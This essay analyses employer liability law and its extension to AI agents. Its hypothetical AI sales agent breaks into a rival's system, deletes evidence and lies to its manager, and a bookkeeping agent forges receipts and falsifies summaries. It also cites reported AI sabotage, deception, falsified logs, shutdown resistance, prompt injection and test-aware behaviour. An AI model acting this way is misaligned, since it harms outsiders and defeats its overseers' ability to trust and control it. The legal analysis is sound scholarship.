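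The company can dismiss the salesman. According to the University of Iowa's *Agency and Employment Law*, most working relationships in the United States are either at will or with independent contractors, and an employer generally needs no reason to end an at-will job. Ticketmaster told Fox Business that it had dismissed the employees involved (*Ticketmaster agrees to pay $10 million fine to resolve fraud, hacking charges*).

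Finally, the salesman is the company's legal agent. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent must act loyally for the benefit of the principal (here, the company), stay within his authority and obey lawful instructions. (A Restatement summarizes American case law, and judges often follow it, although it doesn't bind them.) The salesman disobeyed the company's policy and exposed it to a lawsuit, so it may be able to reclaim the bonus and sue him for its losses.

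### Detours and frolics

Under section 2.04 of the Restatement, an employer is vicariously liable for torts that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. Section 7.07 defines that scope as assigned work and any course of conduct that the employer has a right to control. It excludes acts within an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve "any purpose of the employer".

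The idea is much older than the wording. The UK Supreme Court's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020) quotes *Joel v Morison*, an 1834 English case in which a servant driving his master's cart knocked a man down. The judge said the master would be liable if the servant had merely gone out of his way while on the master's business, even against implied orders (what lawyers now call a detour), but not if the servant had been on "a frolic of his own".

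Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability*, a chapter of a free legal textbook, includes two American cases that show how fine the line can be between acting within the scope of employment and acting outside it. In one, a security guard crashed while driving back to work with soup from a café across the street. Utah's Supreme Court held that a jury could find she was still serving her employer, partly because she was hurrying to eat at her post. In the other, a carpenter crashed on his way back from depositing his paycheck, a trip his supervisor had allowed. Wyoming's Supreme Court held that he was outside the scope of his employment.

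The salesman wanted a bonus, but he could earn it only by winning an account for the company, so his mixed motives don't take him outside the scope of his employment. The previous Restatement, from 1958, said explicitly that an act can be within that scope even if the employer forbade it, the employee knew it was a crime, or he did it partly for himself. The written policy alone therefore won't protect the company.

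The company's lawyers have a better argument in another part of the 1958 text, which required the conduct to be of the kind the employee was hired to perform. It also told courts to consider whether the act was seriously criminal and whether the employer had reason to expect it. The lawyers would argue that burglary is not the kind of work a salesman is hired to do. The 2006 wording is more favourable to the rival, because the salesman intended to serve one of the company's purposes. In 2012, Arizona's Supreme Court likewise considered in *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc* whether the employee was furthering the employer's purposes and whether the employer had a right to control what he did. The choice of Restatement often makes no difference. In 2023 a Maine trial judge found an employer not liable under either, because the employee had not acted to serve the employer.

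Section 7.08 of the 2006 Restatement makes employers liable for some wrongs that serve only the employee. It applies when an agent appears to deal with an outsider on the principal's behalf, and the agent's apparent authority makes the wrong possible or helps to hide it. Authority is apparent when the outsider reasonably believes in it because of something the principal said or did. Suppose the salesman also told the hospital to pay its deposit into an account that he secretly controlled. The theft would benefit only him, but the company would be liable to the hospital because it had sent him there to do business in its name. The rival can't use this rule because the salesman never dealt with the rival on the company's behalf.

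A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would be less predictable. *Civil Liability Under the CFAA* says that an employer can be vicariously liable if the violation was within the scope of employment or the employer directed it. But *Can Employers Be Vicariously Liable Under CFAA*, an article by the US law firm Kasowitz about recruits who bring data from their old jobs, reports that courts disagree. Some allow vicarious liability, some require the employer itself to have broken the Act, and others require only some lesser involvement by the employer.

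### Acts characteristic of the business

Looking for an employee's purpose works badly when the employee does something pointless. One night in March 1963, a Coast Guard seaman named Lane came back drunk to his ship, which was being repaired in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. For no apparent reason, he turned three large wheels on the drydock wall about twenty times each. This opened valves that flooded the tanks on one side of the drydock. The ship slid off its supports and fell against the wall, and parts of the drydock sank.

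The drydock's owner sued the US government and won. Judge Friendly wrote the appeal court's decision, *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), which is reprinted in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*. He accepted that Lane could not have thought he was helping the Coast Guard, but he considered the purpose test artificial. For example, an earlier court had been willing to find a purpose when a drunken boatswain hit a sailor in his bunk, because the boatswain had also shouted at him to get to work. Friendly wrote that a business cannot justly disclaim responsibility for accidents "characteristic of its activities".

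This foreseeability is looser than the kind used in negligence, which covers the particular dangers a careful person would take precautions against. Friendly meant the harm that an employer should expect over the long run in spite of reasonable precautions. Sailors drink ashore and then have to cross the drydock to reach their bunks, so the government should have expected some damage, even if nobody could have predicted what Lane did. The government would not have been liable if Lane had set fire to the bar, or if he had recognised the drydock's guard as his wife's lover and shot him.

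California has a similar rule. In *Bussard v. Minimed* (2003), a clerk who felt ill after breathing pesticide fumes at work drove home and hit another car. The court let the injured driver's claim against the employer proceed, regardless of whether the employer had been negligent, because such an accident was not a "startling or unusual event". It also repeated that, under California law, an act can be within the scope of employment even if it violates an express company policy and doesn't benefit the employer.

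On this approach, the rival would argue that spying is a typical risk of paying salespeople large bonuses to beat competitors. The company could answer that hardly any salespeople break into computers. Even if that is true, the employer in the drydock case was liable although hardly any sailors sink drydocks.

### The Morrisons leak

English courts ask whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do that it can fairly be regarded as done in the ordinary course of employment. The leading recent case concerns Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons who resented a verbal warning for minor misconduct. In November 2013 his manager gave him the payroll data of about 126,000 employees to send to the company's external auditors. He sent it but kept a copy, and in January 2014 he put the data of 98,998 employees on the internet. A court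 later sentenced him to eight years in prison.

A group of 9,263 current and former employees sued Morrisons. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal both ruled for them, stressing that an unbroken chain of events linked Skelton's task to the leak. The UK Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2020. It held that giving Skelton the opportunity to leak the data wasn't enough to make Morrisons liable. His reasons also mattered, and he had been pursuing "a personal vendetta" against the company. The judges knew of no earlier case in which anyone had argued that an employer was vicariously liable for a wrong designed to harm the employer.

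Four years earlier, the same court had held Morrisons liable for a petrol-station attendant who attacked a customer. The attendant seems to have been motivated by racism, but he was ordering the customer to stay away from Morrisons' premises, so he was still purporting to act on the company's business.

Skelton was at least as devious as the salesman. He used an untraceable phone and software that disguises a computer's identity, and he tried to frame a colleague. The court decided the case on the fact that he wasn't trying to further his employer's business, not on his deviousness. The salesman was trying to further his employer's business, so that employer is in a weaker position than Morrisons, although the rival would still have to show a close connection between preparing bids and breaking into files.

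This is hard on the people whose bank details Skelton published, since his hatred of their employer did not reduce the harm to them. They might have done better under Friendly's approach, because a resentful employee with payroll access is a fairly typical risk of employing people, and Skelton's grudge came from work, unlike a quarrel over a man's wife.

### When the employer is also at fault

The rival can also sue the company for its own negligence in hiring, training or supervising the salesman. This claim can succeed even if he acted outside the scope of his employment. It would be strong if the company knew that his last employer had dismissed him for stealing a customer list, or if his manager had seen the rival's price sheet on his desk and asked no questions.

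However, the rival would have to prove that the company was careless, which is harder if the salesman hid the break-in well, because his manager had less reason to suspect it. Hiding the break-in doesn't take it outside the scope of his employment, so vicarious liability is most valuable to victims when an employee has deceived a careful employer. In the Morrisons case, the trial judge rejected every claim that the company itself had breached a duty, which left the claimants with only vicarious liability.

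A company can also become responsible later through ratification, which means adopting an act that someone did on its behalf without authority. Courts then treat the act as if the company had authorised it from the start. The company must know the important facts, so it does not ratify the break-in by keeping the hospital's contract while it still believes the story about the hint. If the manager learns the truth in June, pays the bonus anyway and asks for the rival's next bid, the company has ratified the break-in. Some courts also treat keeping the employee on after learning what he did as evidence of ratification.

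Ticketmaster would have struggled to claim that its employee had deceived it. Executives received the rival's passwords by email, and at least 14 employees of Ticketmaster and its parent company attended a meeting where the man who had kept the passwords used them to log in to the rival's system. Ticketmaster later promoted him and gave him a raise. According to SecurityWeek, the company paid $110 million in 2018 to settle the rival's civil suit, well before it agreed to the $10 million criminal fine.

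### Whose knowledge counts

Some claims depend on what the company knew. Suppose the hospital's contract included a promise that the bid had used no confidential information from competitors. The director who signed the contract believed this, but the salesman knew it was false.

A company can know things only through people. If an employee knows something relevant to his duties, courts therefore generally impute that knowledge to the employer, meaning they treat the employer as knowing it too. The adverse-interest exception applies when an employee acts against the employer's interest and solely for his own purposes or someone else's. One reason for the exception is that someone who is cheating the company is unlikely to report himself.

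The exception would apply to someone like Skelton. It probably wouldn't apply to the salesman, whose fraud won the company a contract, so a court could find that the company knew its promise was false. Even when an employee is completely disloyal, courts may still impute the employee's knowledge to the company to protect an outsider who dealt with it in good faith, as the hospital did, or because the company knowingly kept the benefit. The exception also doesn't protect an employer from vicarious liability, which doesn't require the employer to have known anything.

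### Why an innocent employer pays

One reason is compensation. The salesman can't pay $350,000, while the company can insure against such losses and spread the cost across its customers. In a passage the UK Supreme Court quotes, Lord Nicholls called a victim's claim against the employee alone a remedy "of doubtful value". But Friendly pointed out that a greater ability to pay is not enough to make someone legally responsible. If it were, the rival could recover its loss from any large company.

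Deterrence is a reason to make this particular company pay. The company decides whom to hire, what to monitor and how large the bonuses are. A court would be unlikely to call a $20,000 bonus careless, but a company that has to pay for the resulting break-ins may reconsider it. Friendly was sceptical of this argument too. He doubted that liability would lead employers to screen staff more carefully, and he noted that the drydock's owner could have prevented the flood by locking the valves. Similarly, the rival could have cancelled the old password.

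Friendly relied on fairness instead. The company profits from its sales force, so it should bear the losses that sales forces typically cause, rather than leave them with a rival that gained nothing and had no say in hiring the salesman. This argument is weaker when the employer is the target. Morrisons gained nothing from the leak and spent more than £2.26 million on the immediate aftermath, although it benefited from having someone process its payroll data.

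These reasons affect whether the rule can extend to software, as Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* proposes. A company can profit from an AI agent and insure against the harm it does, much as it can with a salesman. But vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a tort that someone else committed. The salesman, unlike the AI agent, is a person the rival could have sued.

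## Do the rules for employees carry over to AI agents?

Suppose the office-supply company rents an AI sales agent instead of hiring the salesman. The agent comes from a software firm, which built it on a model trained by a separate AI company. The sales manager tells the agent to win the hospital's account and gives it the policy against using competitors' confidential information. The agent finds the old password in an archived email, copies the rival's bid, undercuts it and deletes the copy. It tells the manager that it worked out the price from public records. The rival loses the same $350,000.

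### What changes when the salesman is software

The agent isn't a legal person, so the rival can't sue it. The rival loses little by this, since the salesman couldn't have paid $350,000 anyway, but the company may lose more. Huberman (2021) points out in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* that an employer who pays for an employee's tort can typically try to recover the money from the employee. The company can't recover money from software, so it would have to rely on its contract with the software firm.

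The company can cancel its subscription immediately, but this achieves less than firing someone. A dismissed salesman loses his income and perhaps his reputation, and his colleagues take note. The AI model keeps working for the software firm's other customers unchanged unless somebody retrains it. Kolt (2026) adds in *Governing AI Agents* that switching off an agent can be expensive if a business depends on it, and that some agents may be able to resist shutdown.

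The hospital's position also differs, because no human at the company knew that the company's promise about confidential information was false. The hospital can still sue for breach of the promise, which doesn't generally depend on what the company knew. For a fraud claim, however, a court would have to decide whether a company "knows" what is in its software's records.

Other consequences stay the same. The rival can still accuse the company itself of negligence, for example in leaving old passwords where the agent could find them. If the manager discovers the break-in and tells the agent to get the rival's next bid the same way, a human employee has ordered the crime, so the rival no longer has to argue that the company is liable for what its software did on its own.

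The rival may even find it easier to prove what an agent did than what a salesman did, since a salesman can burn his notes and lie in court. An agent's log may list every file it opened, and engineers can rerun the model from a point just before the break-in to see how often it does the same thing, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But agents can falsify records too, as some did during the Hugging Face attack.

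The biggest practical difference is scale. A dishonest salesman harms the few competitors he deals with, but if a model tends to use any password it finds, every company that gives it a similar task runs the same risk at the same time.

| | Scheming employee | Scheming AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Personal liability | The victim can sue him | None, because it isn't a legal person |
| Assets | Usually too few to cover a large loss | None |
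| Fear of punishment | He may lose his job, reputation or freedom | It has none of these to lose |
| Loyalty | He owes it by law but may betray it for money or a grudge | It owes none by law, and several companies shape its behaviour |
| Dismissal | Removes him and warns his colleagues | Ends one customer's use of the model |
| Evidence of motive | Testimony, messages, the terms of his bonus | Logs and reruns; its own explanations are weak proof |
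| Copies acting at once | One | Possibly thousands |

### Why there may be no wrong to pass on

A court can hold the company liable for the agent's tort only if it finds that the agent committed one, and a tort is a breach of a duty that the law places on a person. Kolt notes that the Restatement of Agency also restricts the roles of principal and agent to persons, meaning individuals, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. An AI agent is not a person in this sense. Huberman observes that, on a traditional reading of tort law, harm done by an AI agent resembles harm done by a natural event, unless the victim can trace it to a human's wrongdoing.

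Huberman finds this result hard to defend. A company that sends a person to do a job is liable for the torts that person commits while doing it. If the company sends a machine to do the same job for the same reasons, and the machine causes the same harm, that rule does not apply. The victim then has to show that a human was careless or that the product was defective, and carelessness is hard to show when the agent has deceived a careful company.

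### Treating the agent as an employee anyway

In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) proposes that the law treat AI systems as legal agents that can't pay damages. Whoever controls a system would be its principal and would be strictly liable for the harm it does. Lior's reasons resemble those for holding an innocent employer liable for an employee's wrongs. Victims can do little to protect themselves, whereas the principal can train the system, supervise it and buy insurance.

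Strict liability affects how much a company uses AI agents, as well as how carefully. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care on every job pays nothing, no matter how many jobs it gives to agents. If strict liability makes it pay for each break-in, it may decide that some jobs aren't worth giving to an agent.

Lior identifies the principal by asking who had the most ability to monitor and guide the system. Lior expects this to be mainly designers and manufacturers while a technology is new, and increasingly owners and operators as its use spreads. The sales agent's principal might be the office-supply company, which chose the agent's task and the files it could read, or the software firm, which decided what the agent could do with a password. If both had enough control, both would be principals, and the rival could collect the whole sum from either.

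Lior's rule is broader than the one for human employees. Employees have private lives and motives, so some of their wrongs fall outside their jobs. Lior argues that an AI system has no interests of its own and exists only to serve its principal, so nothing it does can fall outside the principal's liability. The danger is "excessive loyalty", which leads a system to take extreme measures to finish its task.

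That describes the break-in well, but not the behavior of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which secretly sabotaged its own team's experiment in Lynch and colleagues' simulation. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin, who made the same assumption as Lior when she wrote in 2000 that, outside science fiction, a computer "will not embark on a frolic of its own". A court could still make the principal pay for an agent that works against it, but it would need a reason other than the agent's loyalty.

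Huberman's proposal keeps more of the limits that protect employers. It treats machines as "pure legal agents", whose acts can make others liable but never themselves. A court would take three steps:

1. It compares the machine's outward behaviour with that of a reasonable person doing the same job. If a self-driving car misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian, it has acted negligently if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign. Nobody has to search the code for a defect.
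2. It treats the use of the machine as a relationship like employment, because the machine works for someone else's purposes.
3. It asks whether the harm is a characteristic risk of giving the machine that task. Driving errors would be a characteristic risk of using a self-driving car. If the car ran its engine in a garage to recharge its battery and the fumes killed a passenger, the death might not be.

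The last step comes from the case of the drunken seaman and the drydock. Huberman also uses the case to answer another scholar, David Vladeck, who had warned that the agency relationship may break down when a machine chooses its own course of action. Huberman's answer is that employers are often liable for conduct they never authorised.

On this approach, the rival would easily show that a reasonable salesperson doesn't use a stolen password, but would find it harder to show that break-ins are a characteristic risk of using a sales agent. In 2021 a company could plausibly have said that sales software doesn't hack competitors, but that claim is less convincing since the Hugging Face attack.

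Huberman's examples are mostly accidents, which tort law judges by outward conduct. Scheming is often closer to fraud, which depends on what the wrongdoer knew. Huberman treats the machine's intentions as a legal fiction and takes no position on whether machines have mental states. A court could extend the fiction to knowledge by looking at what the agent had on record when it made a false statement. The sales agent, for example, had just copied the rival's bid when it told the manager that the price came from public records.

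The proposal also leaves open who the employer is. It could be the user, whose goals the machine pursues, or the companies that designed and sold it, which gave it its tendencies. Huberman leaves this choice to policy, so the rival would have a claim, but it isn't settled whom the rival could sue.

### When an agent's drift counts as a frolic

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts look at the log of what the user and the agent did, and ask four questions about the step that caused the harm:

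- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of stated subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without asking for confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or something that affects outsiders?

If the chain is intact, the agent was pursuing the user's goal, even if it used a forbidden method. If there is no chain, the agent has replaced the user's goal with another, and Yao compares this to an employee's frolic.

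One of Yao's four cases draws on lawsuits against Character Technologies, which offers companion chatbots. In Yao's version, a chatbot talks with a vulnerable user over a long period and gradually begins to encourage self-harm. The user never asks for this in the log, and no series of steps connects the encouragement to the user's aims in the conversation. Yao therefore classifies the chatbot's conduct as a frolic.

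A human employee on a frolic, meaning one who has left his duties for his own purposes, has to pay for the harm himself. Yao can't make the chatbot pay, so the developer is liable instead, under strict product liability. The chatbot is defective because the developer built it so that it could stray this far from its task without having to check whether it was still doing what the user wanted.

Holding the developer liable may well be right, but the idea of a frolic does little to support that conclusion. It removes the user's liability, and here the user is the victim, whom nobody was trying to hold liable. The idea would matter more if an agent had strayed from its task and harmed an outsider, for example if the sales agent began publishing insults about a competitor for reasons unconnected with any sale.

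The break-in isn't a frolic under Yao's test, because stealing the bid was a way to win the account. Yao would compare the office-supply company to a customer who hires an independent contractor, sets the goal and leaves the method to the contractor. Such a customer generally isn't liable for the contractor's torts. The company would therefore be liable only if it had controlled or knowingly approved the method. Otherwise, the rival would have to sue the software firm or the AI company for giving the agent so much freedom without a check.

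Yao and Lior could therefore reach opposite results on the same facts. The office-supply company pays if the agent is like an employee and the company is its principal, but probably doesn't if the agent is like a contractor. The contractor comparison suits a company that types one sentence and waits for a signed contract. It suits a company less well if it writes detailed instructions and approves each email, because control over how the work is done distinguishes an employer from a contractor's customer.

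Yao's test relies on the log, which creates a further problem because a scheming agent may state a false subgoal or delete the entry that matters. Yao would require developers and deployers to keep records that reveal tampering, and would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging if records are missing or unreliable. This seems fair to the rival even when the agent alone spoiled the record, because the rival could not have protected it.

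### Several companies behind one agent

The salesman had one employer, but Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that an AI agent's developers keep a lasting and partly hidden influence over it while it supposedly acts for its user. Lee calls these developers "shadow principals" and argues that agency law has no adequate way of dealing with them.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, list more parties. One company trains the model, another may run it, and a third may write the instructions and connect the tools. The user gives the agent a task without seeing what the others have done. Outsiders can also redirect an agent by hiding instructions in a document that it reads. Cheong and colleagues cite a study of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Unlike a salesman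 who does this for a secret commission, the model gains nothing. The benefit goes to a company that the user may not know is involved.

The analogy can still hold when an AI agent has several principals. Human agents sometimes have more than one, and the Restatement has a rule for people who appoint an agent together. Lior would hold all the principals liable. Joint liability would help the rival, which can't see who wrote which instruction. Lee also wants to adapt existing agency law instead of abandoning it.

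Cheong and colleagues warn that it could also cover firms with little practical control, such as a supplier of training data. Lior's test of who could monitor and guide the agent would exclude most of these firms, but a court might need private records from several companies to apply the test.

### Can the rule work on software?

Cheong and colleagues argue, much as DeBardeleben does, that liability can't deter an AI agent because it has nothing to lose. Kolt adds that making an agent care about its own money could create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to control.

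Cheong and colleagues also doubt that an AI agent can be loyal in the way the law requires of a human agent, because it has to balance its user's wishes against its developer's rules. They don't recommend removing this conflict, since an agent that ignored safety rules to please its user would be dangerous.

These are good reasons not to rely on lawsuits to deter the agent itself, but vicarious liability puts the pressure on the employer, and the companies behind an AI agent have money and reputations to protect.

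The rival's claim doesn't depend on loyalty either, since the salesman's disloyalty didn't protect his employer. Cheong and colleagues accept that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk, although they don't think the employment test fits.

They have a stronger argument about how courts decide whether a wrong fell within the scope of employment. Courts often consider human failings such as drunkenness, tiredness or a private motive. AI agents don't get drunk or tired, and it may be impossible to say whether one meant to serve its user. Judge Friendly's approach in the drydock case partly avoids this difficulty, because it depends on which harms are characteristic of the activity. Those harms may be easier to identify for software than for people, because a developer can give the same agent the same sales task 1,000 times and count the break-ins. However, an agent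 that recognises it is being tested may behave differently.

Kolt mainly worries that the usual ways of controlling agents may fail with AI agents. A manager can sit beside a salesman and read his emails, but an AI agent may work too fast and on too many tasks for anyone to follow. The manager may also be unable to tell whether its decisions are good. Checking everything by hand would defeat the purpose of using the agent. A company could have other AI systems watch the agent, but they may fail in similar ways.

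Kolt also argues that incentives address the wrong problem, because AI agents often cause harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty. That is less true of scheming. The sales agent was competent enough to find the password, win the account and hide how it did so.

If monitoring is difficult, the case for liability without fault becomes stronger. In a negligence claim, the office-supply company could avoid liability by showing that no reasonable supervision would have caught the break-in. Under vicarious liability it would still have to pay, so it would have a reason to take precautions beyond supervision, such as keeping passwords out of the agent's reach, restricting the sites it can visit or giving it fewer tasks. Kolt includes liability among three principles for governing AI agents.

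However, a small business that rents an agent can't judge these risks as well as the company that trained the model. It may also be unable to find affordable insurance, because a single fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Both problems are reasons to hold the developer, and not only the user, responsible for what the agent does.

### What tribunals have done

In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its website's chatbot told a customer, without deciding whether software can commit a tort. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death in 2022. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the site, didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the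 refund.

Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It ruled that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

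The tribunal found Air Canada itself negligent and did not hold it vicariously liable for a wrong by the chatbot. The decision therefore helps a victim less if the company tested its agent thoroughly and the agent deceived it. Moffatt was also a customer who had relied on the airline's website, while the rival had no dealings with the office-supply company. And a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts.

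In *Mobley v Workday*, a job applicant sued the company that supplied the screening software instead of the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him. US laws against job discrimination also apply to an employer's agents. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be one, because the complaint alleged that employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She saw no reason to treat screening by software differently from screening by a person. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools had discriminated against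 anyone.

In this case the alleged legal agent is Workday, a company that applicants can sue, and not its software. The judge was applying discrimination statutes, so the rival couldn't directly use the ruling in a claim over a break-in. But a court could follow the same reasoning and ask which company had agreed to do the work. For the stolen bid, that would be the software firm, which rented out its agent to do a salesman's job.

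## Is a company careless if its AI system does something nobody intended?

Nobody at the bakery, the bookkeeping service or the AI company wanted the flour mill to receive a forged receipt. That is no defence to a negligence claim, which depends on how careful a company was, whatever it intended. Suppose the mill sues the AI company, which developed the model, and the bookkeeping service, which deployed it. Against each of them it must prove four things:

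- Duty: the law required the company to take care not to cause this kind of harm to people in the mill's position.
- Breach: the company took less care than a reasonable company would have.
- Causation: the lack of care led to the harm, closely enough for the law to hold the company liable.
- Damage: the mill suffered a loss that the law compensates.

### Duty and damage

*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a California Assembly analysis written for legislators, gives the example of a company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars but skips several recommended safety checks to save money. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping and badly injures a pedestrian. The company owed the public a duty of care, and a reasonable company would have tested how the software handled road closures.

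The mill has a harder case because it lost only money. American courts generally recognise no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't come from an injury or damage to their property. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), illustrates the rule with *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). Accountants had carelessly audited a client, and an outsider relied on their report when lending the client money. New York's highest court refused to make the accountants pay.

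Ramakrishnan then imagines a model that cheats someone out of money to keep its user's online business profitable, much as the bookkeeping agent cheated the mill. Existing law would treat the developer, even a careless one, like the accountants, or like a famous stock trader whose escaped parrot chatters about share prices. The trader owes nothing to people who invest on the parrot's advice.

The rival whose bid the sales agent stole would face a similar obstacle. Ramakrishnan notes that if a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, tort law does not let the company recover the cost of dealing with the intrusion. The rival might therefore have to rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to recover the $50,000 it spent investigating.

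Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill this gap with a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be fraud, or another intentional tort or crime, if a human did it. One argument for the duty is that many developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour. Another is that a developer has made the agent that commits the fraud, whereas an employer has only hired the person who does.

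The nearest precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim's claim against an investment bank go ahead. The bank had allegedly failed to supervise an employee although it knew, or should have known, that the employee might commit fraud. This reasoning applies to the bookkeeping service at least as well as to the AI company, since the service can supervise the agent's daily work. But if a court declined to extend this duty of supervision to the mill's case, the mill would lose however careless the two companies had been.

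### Breach and the Hand test

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave a barge in New York Harbor with nobody on board. He compared three quantities: the burden of taking a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss if the accident happened (L). The owner should take the precaution if B is less than P × L. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so it is more useful to compare a precaution's burden with the expected loss it prevents.

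To see how the test might apply to the bookkeeping service, suppose its agent does a million jobs a year and forges a receipt in one job out of 50,000. Each forgery costs somebody $4,000, so the expected loss is 8 cents per job. The service considers three precautions.

| Precaution | Cost per job | Expected loss prevented per job | Does the test require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager reads the agent's evening summaries | 1 cent | Almost none, because the agent lists forged receipts as genuine | No |
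| Software compares every receipt with the bank's records | 3 cents | 6 cents | Yes |
| Staff also read every document before it goes out | 50 cents | The remaining 2 cents | No |

Reading the agent's summaries would be a sensible way to catch honest mistakes, but a scheming agent falsifies its summaries. The service should instead spend its money comparing the agent's work with records the agent can't edit.

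The result depends heavily on the probability. Suppose the agent forged receipts in four jobs out of 1,000, the rate in the AI company's hypothetical tests. The expected loss would then be $16 per job, and $4 of it would remain with the software in place. Paying staff 50 cents to prevent that $4 loss would be well worth it. A developer that keeps such a test result to itself therefore leads its customers to take too little care. A court would judge the service by the risk it knew or should have known about, and the AI company by the rate in its own tests.

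The amounts can be much larger for an AI developer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A $10 million safety programme would cut the probability from 2% to 1%, a $50 million programme to 0.5%, and a $200 million programme to 0.1%. Choosing the second programme over the first would cost $40 million more and prevent $1 billion of expected loss. Choosing the third over the second would cost another $150 million and prevent another $800 million. Under Hand's test, the developer should therefore pay for the third programme.

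In practice, nobody knows these probabilities exactly. California's standard jury instruction on negligence contains no formula. Jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, and they may look at what others recommend. Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, points to guidance in which US cybersecurity agencies urge companies to give AI agents no more access than they need, keep logs and have people oversee the agents. The mill could cite this guidance if the bookkeeping service had done none of those things.

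The mill may still struggle to learn what precautions the AI company took, and to find an expert who understands them and doesn't depend on the AI industry. Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone when the model has plainly malfunctioned, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Courts already allow a similar inference, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), when an accident is of a kind that usually results from negligence. The company could still rebut this inference by showing it had been careful.

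### Must the company foresee the exact trick?

A company breaches its duty of care when it ignores a risk that a reasonable company would have foreseen. Lior (2024) observes in *Holding AI Accountable* that AI companies often claim they can't know how a system reached a harmful decision. Ramakrishnan answers that courts don't need to know this. Without studying anyone's brain, courts decide whether an employer trained and supervised its staff properly, and they can similarly examine an AI company's tests, policies and release decisions.

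How foreseeable the mill's loss was depends on how precisely we describe it. Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would forge a receipt for $4,000 worth of flour in late March, so nearly every company would be excused if we described losses that precisely. But almost anyone could foresee that an AI agent might cause some harm to somebody, and no company would be excused under a description that broad.

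American law takes a middle course. Open Casebook quotes section 29 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which makes a defendant liable for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. Letting the agent send unchecked receipts was careless because the agent might deceive someone about a payment. The forged receipt caused that kind of harm, so the companies didn't need to foresee the details to be liable. Under the same rule, they wouldn't be liable if the mill's truck crashed while delivering the flour. The truck would not have been on the road without the forgery, but the risk of a crash isn't what made it careless to leave receipts unchecked.

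Published tests matter because they make deception a known risk. Ramakrishnan argues that fraud by AI agents is readily foreseeable because researchers have already seen advanced models deceive people in experiments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warned legislators about this in May 2025, describing a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots off a website and told the worker it was a person with poor eyesight. A bookkeeping service that gives an agent access to its customers' accounts in 2026 can hardly claim that it could not have imagined such deception.

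This evidence is weaker when it concerns a different model or task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's covert sabotage in Lynch and colleagues' simulation doesn't prove that another company's model will forge receipts. The developers of the ten models that never acted covertly there could cite that record in court, but each model had only 20 runs. A model that acts covertly 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of never doing so in 20 runs. A clean result in a small test is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will behave over a million jobs.

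### Does this reward companies for not testing?

If test results make deception foreseeable, a company might prefer not to test. Suppose the AI company found its four forgeries in testing, while a competitor ran no tests. When both companies' models later forge receipts, a victim can use the first company's own files to show that it knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan warns that such records can also help a victim prove causation and can expose the company to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the company. Ramakrishnan worries more about this disincentive to test in AI than in most industries, because much of the expertise needed to discover the risks is inside the companies.

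Ignorance is a poor defence because negligence covers what a company should have known as well as what it did know. Skipping a test can itself be the breach, as it was for the maker of the navigation software. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) makes the related argument that potential liability gives companies a financial reason to test thoroughly and keep monitoring their systems.

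A company can also use its testing as evidence that it took care. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in his death, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly before release. If courts adopted Ramakrishnan's rule on malfunctions, a company that had run no tests would struggle to rebut the inference that it had been careless.

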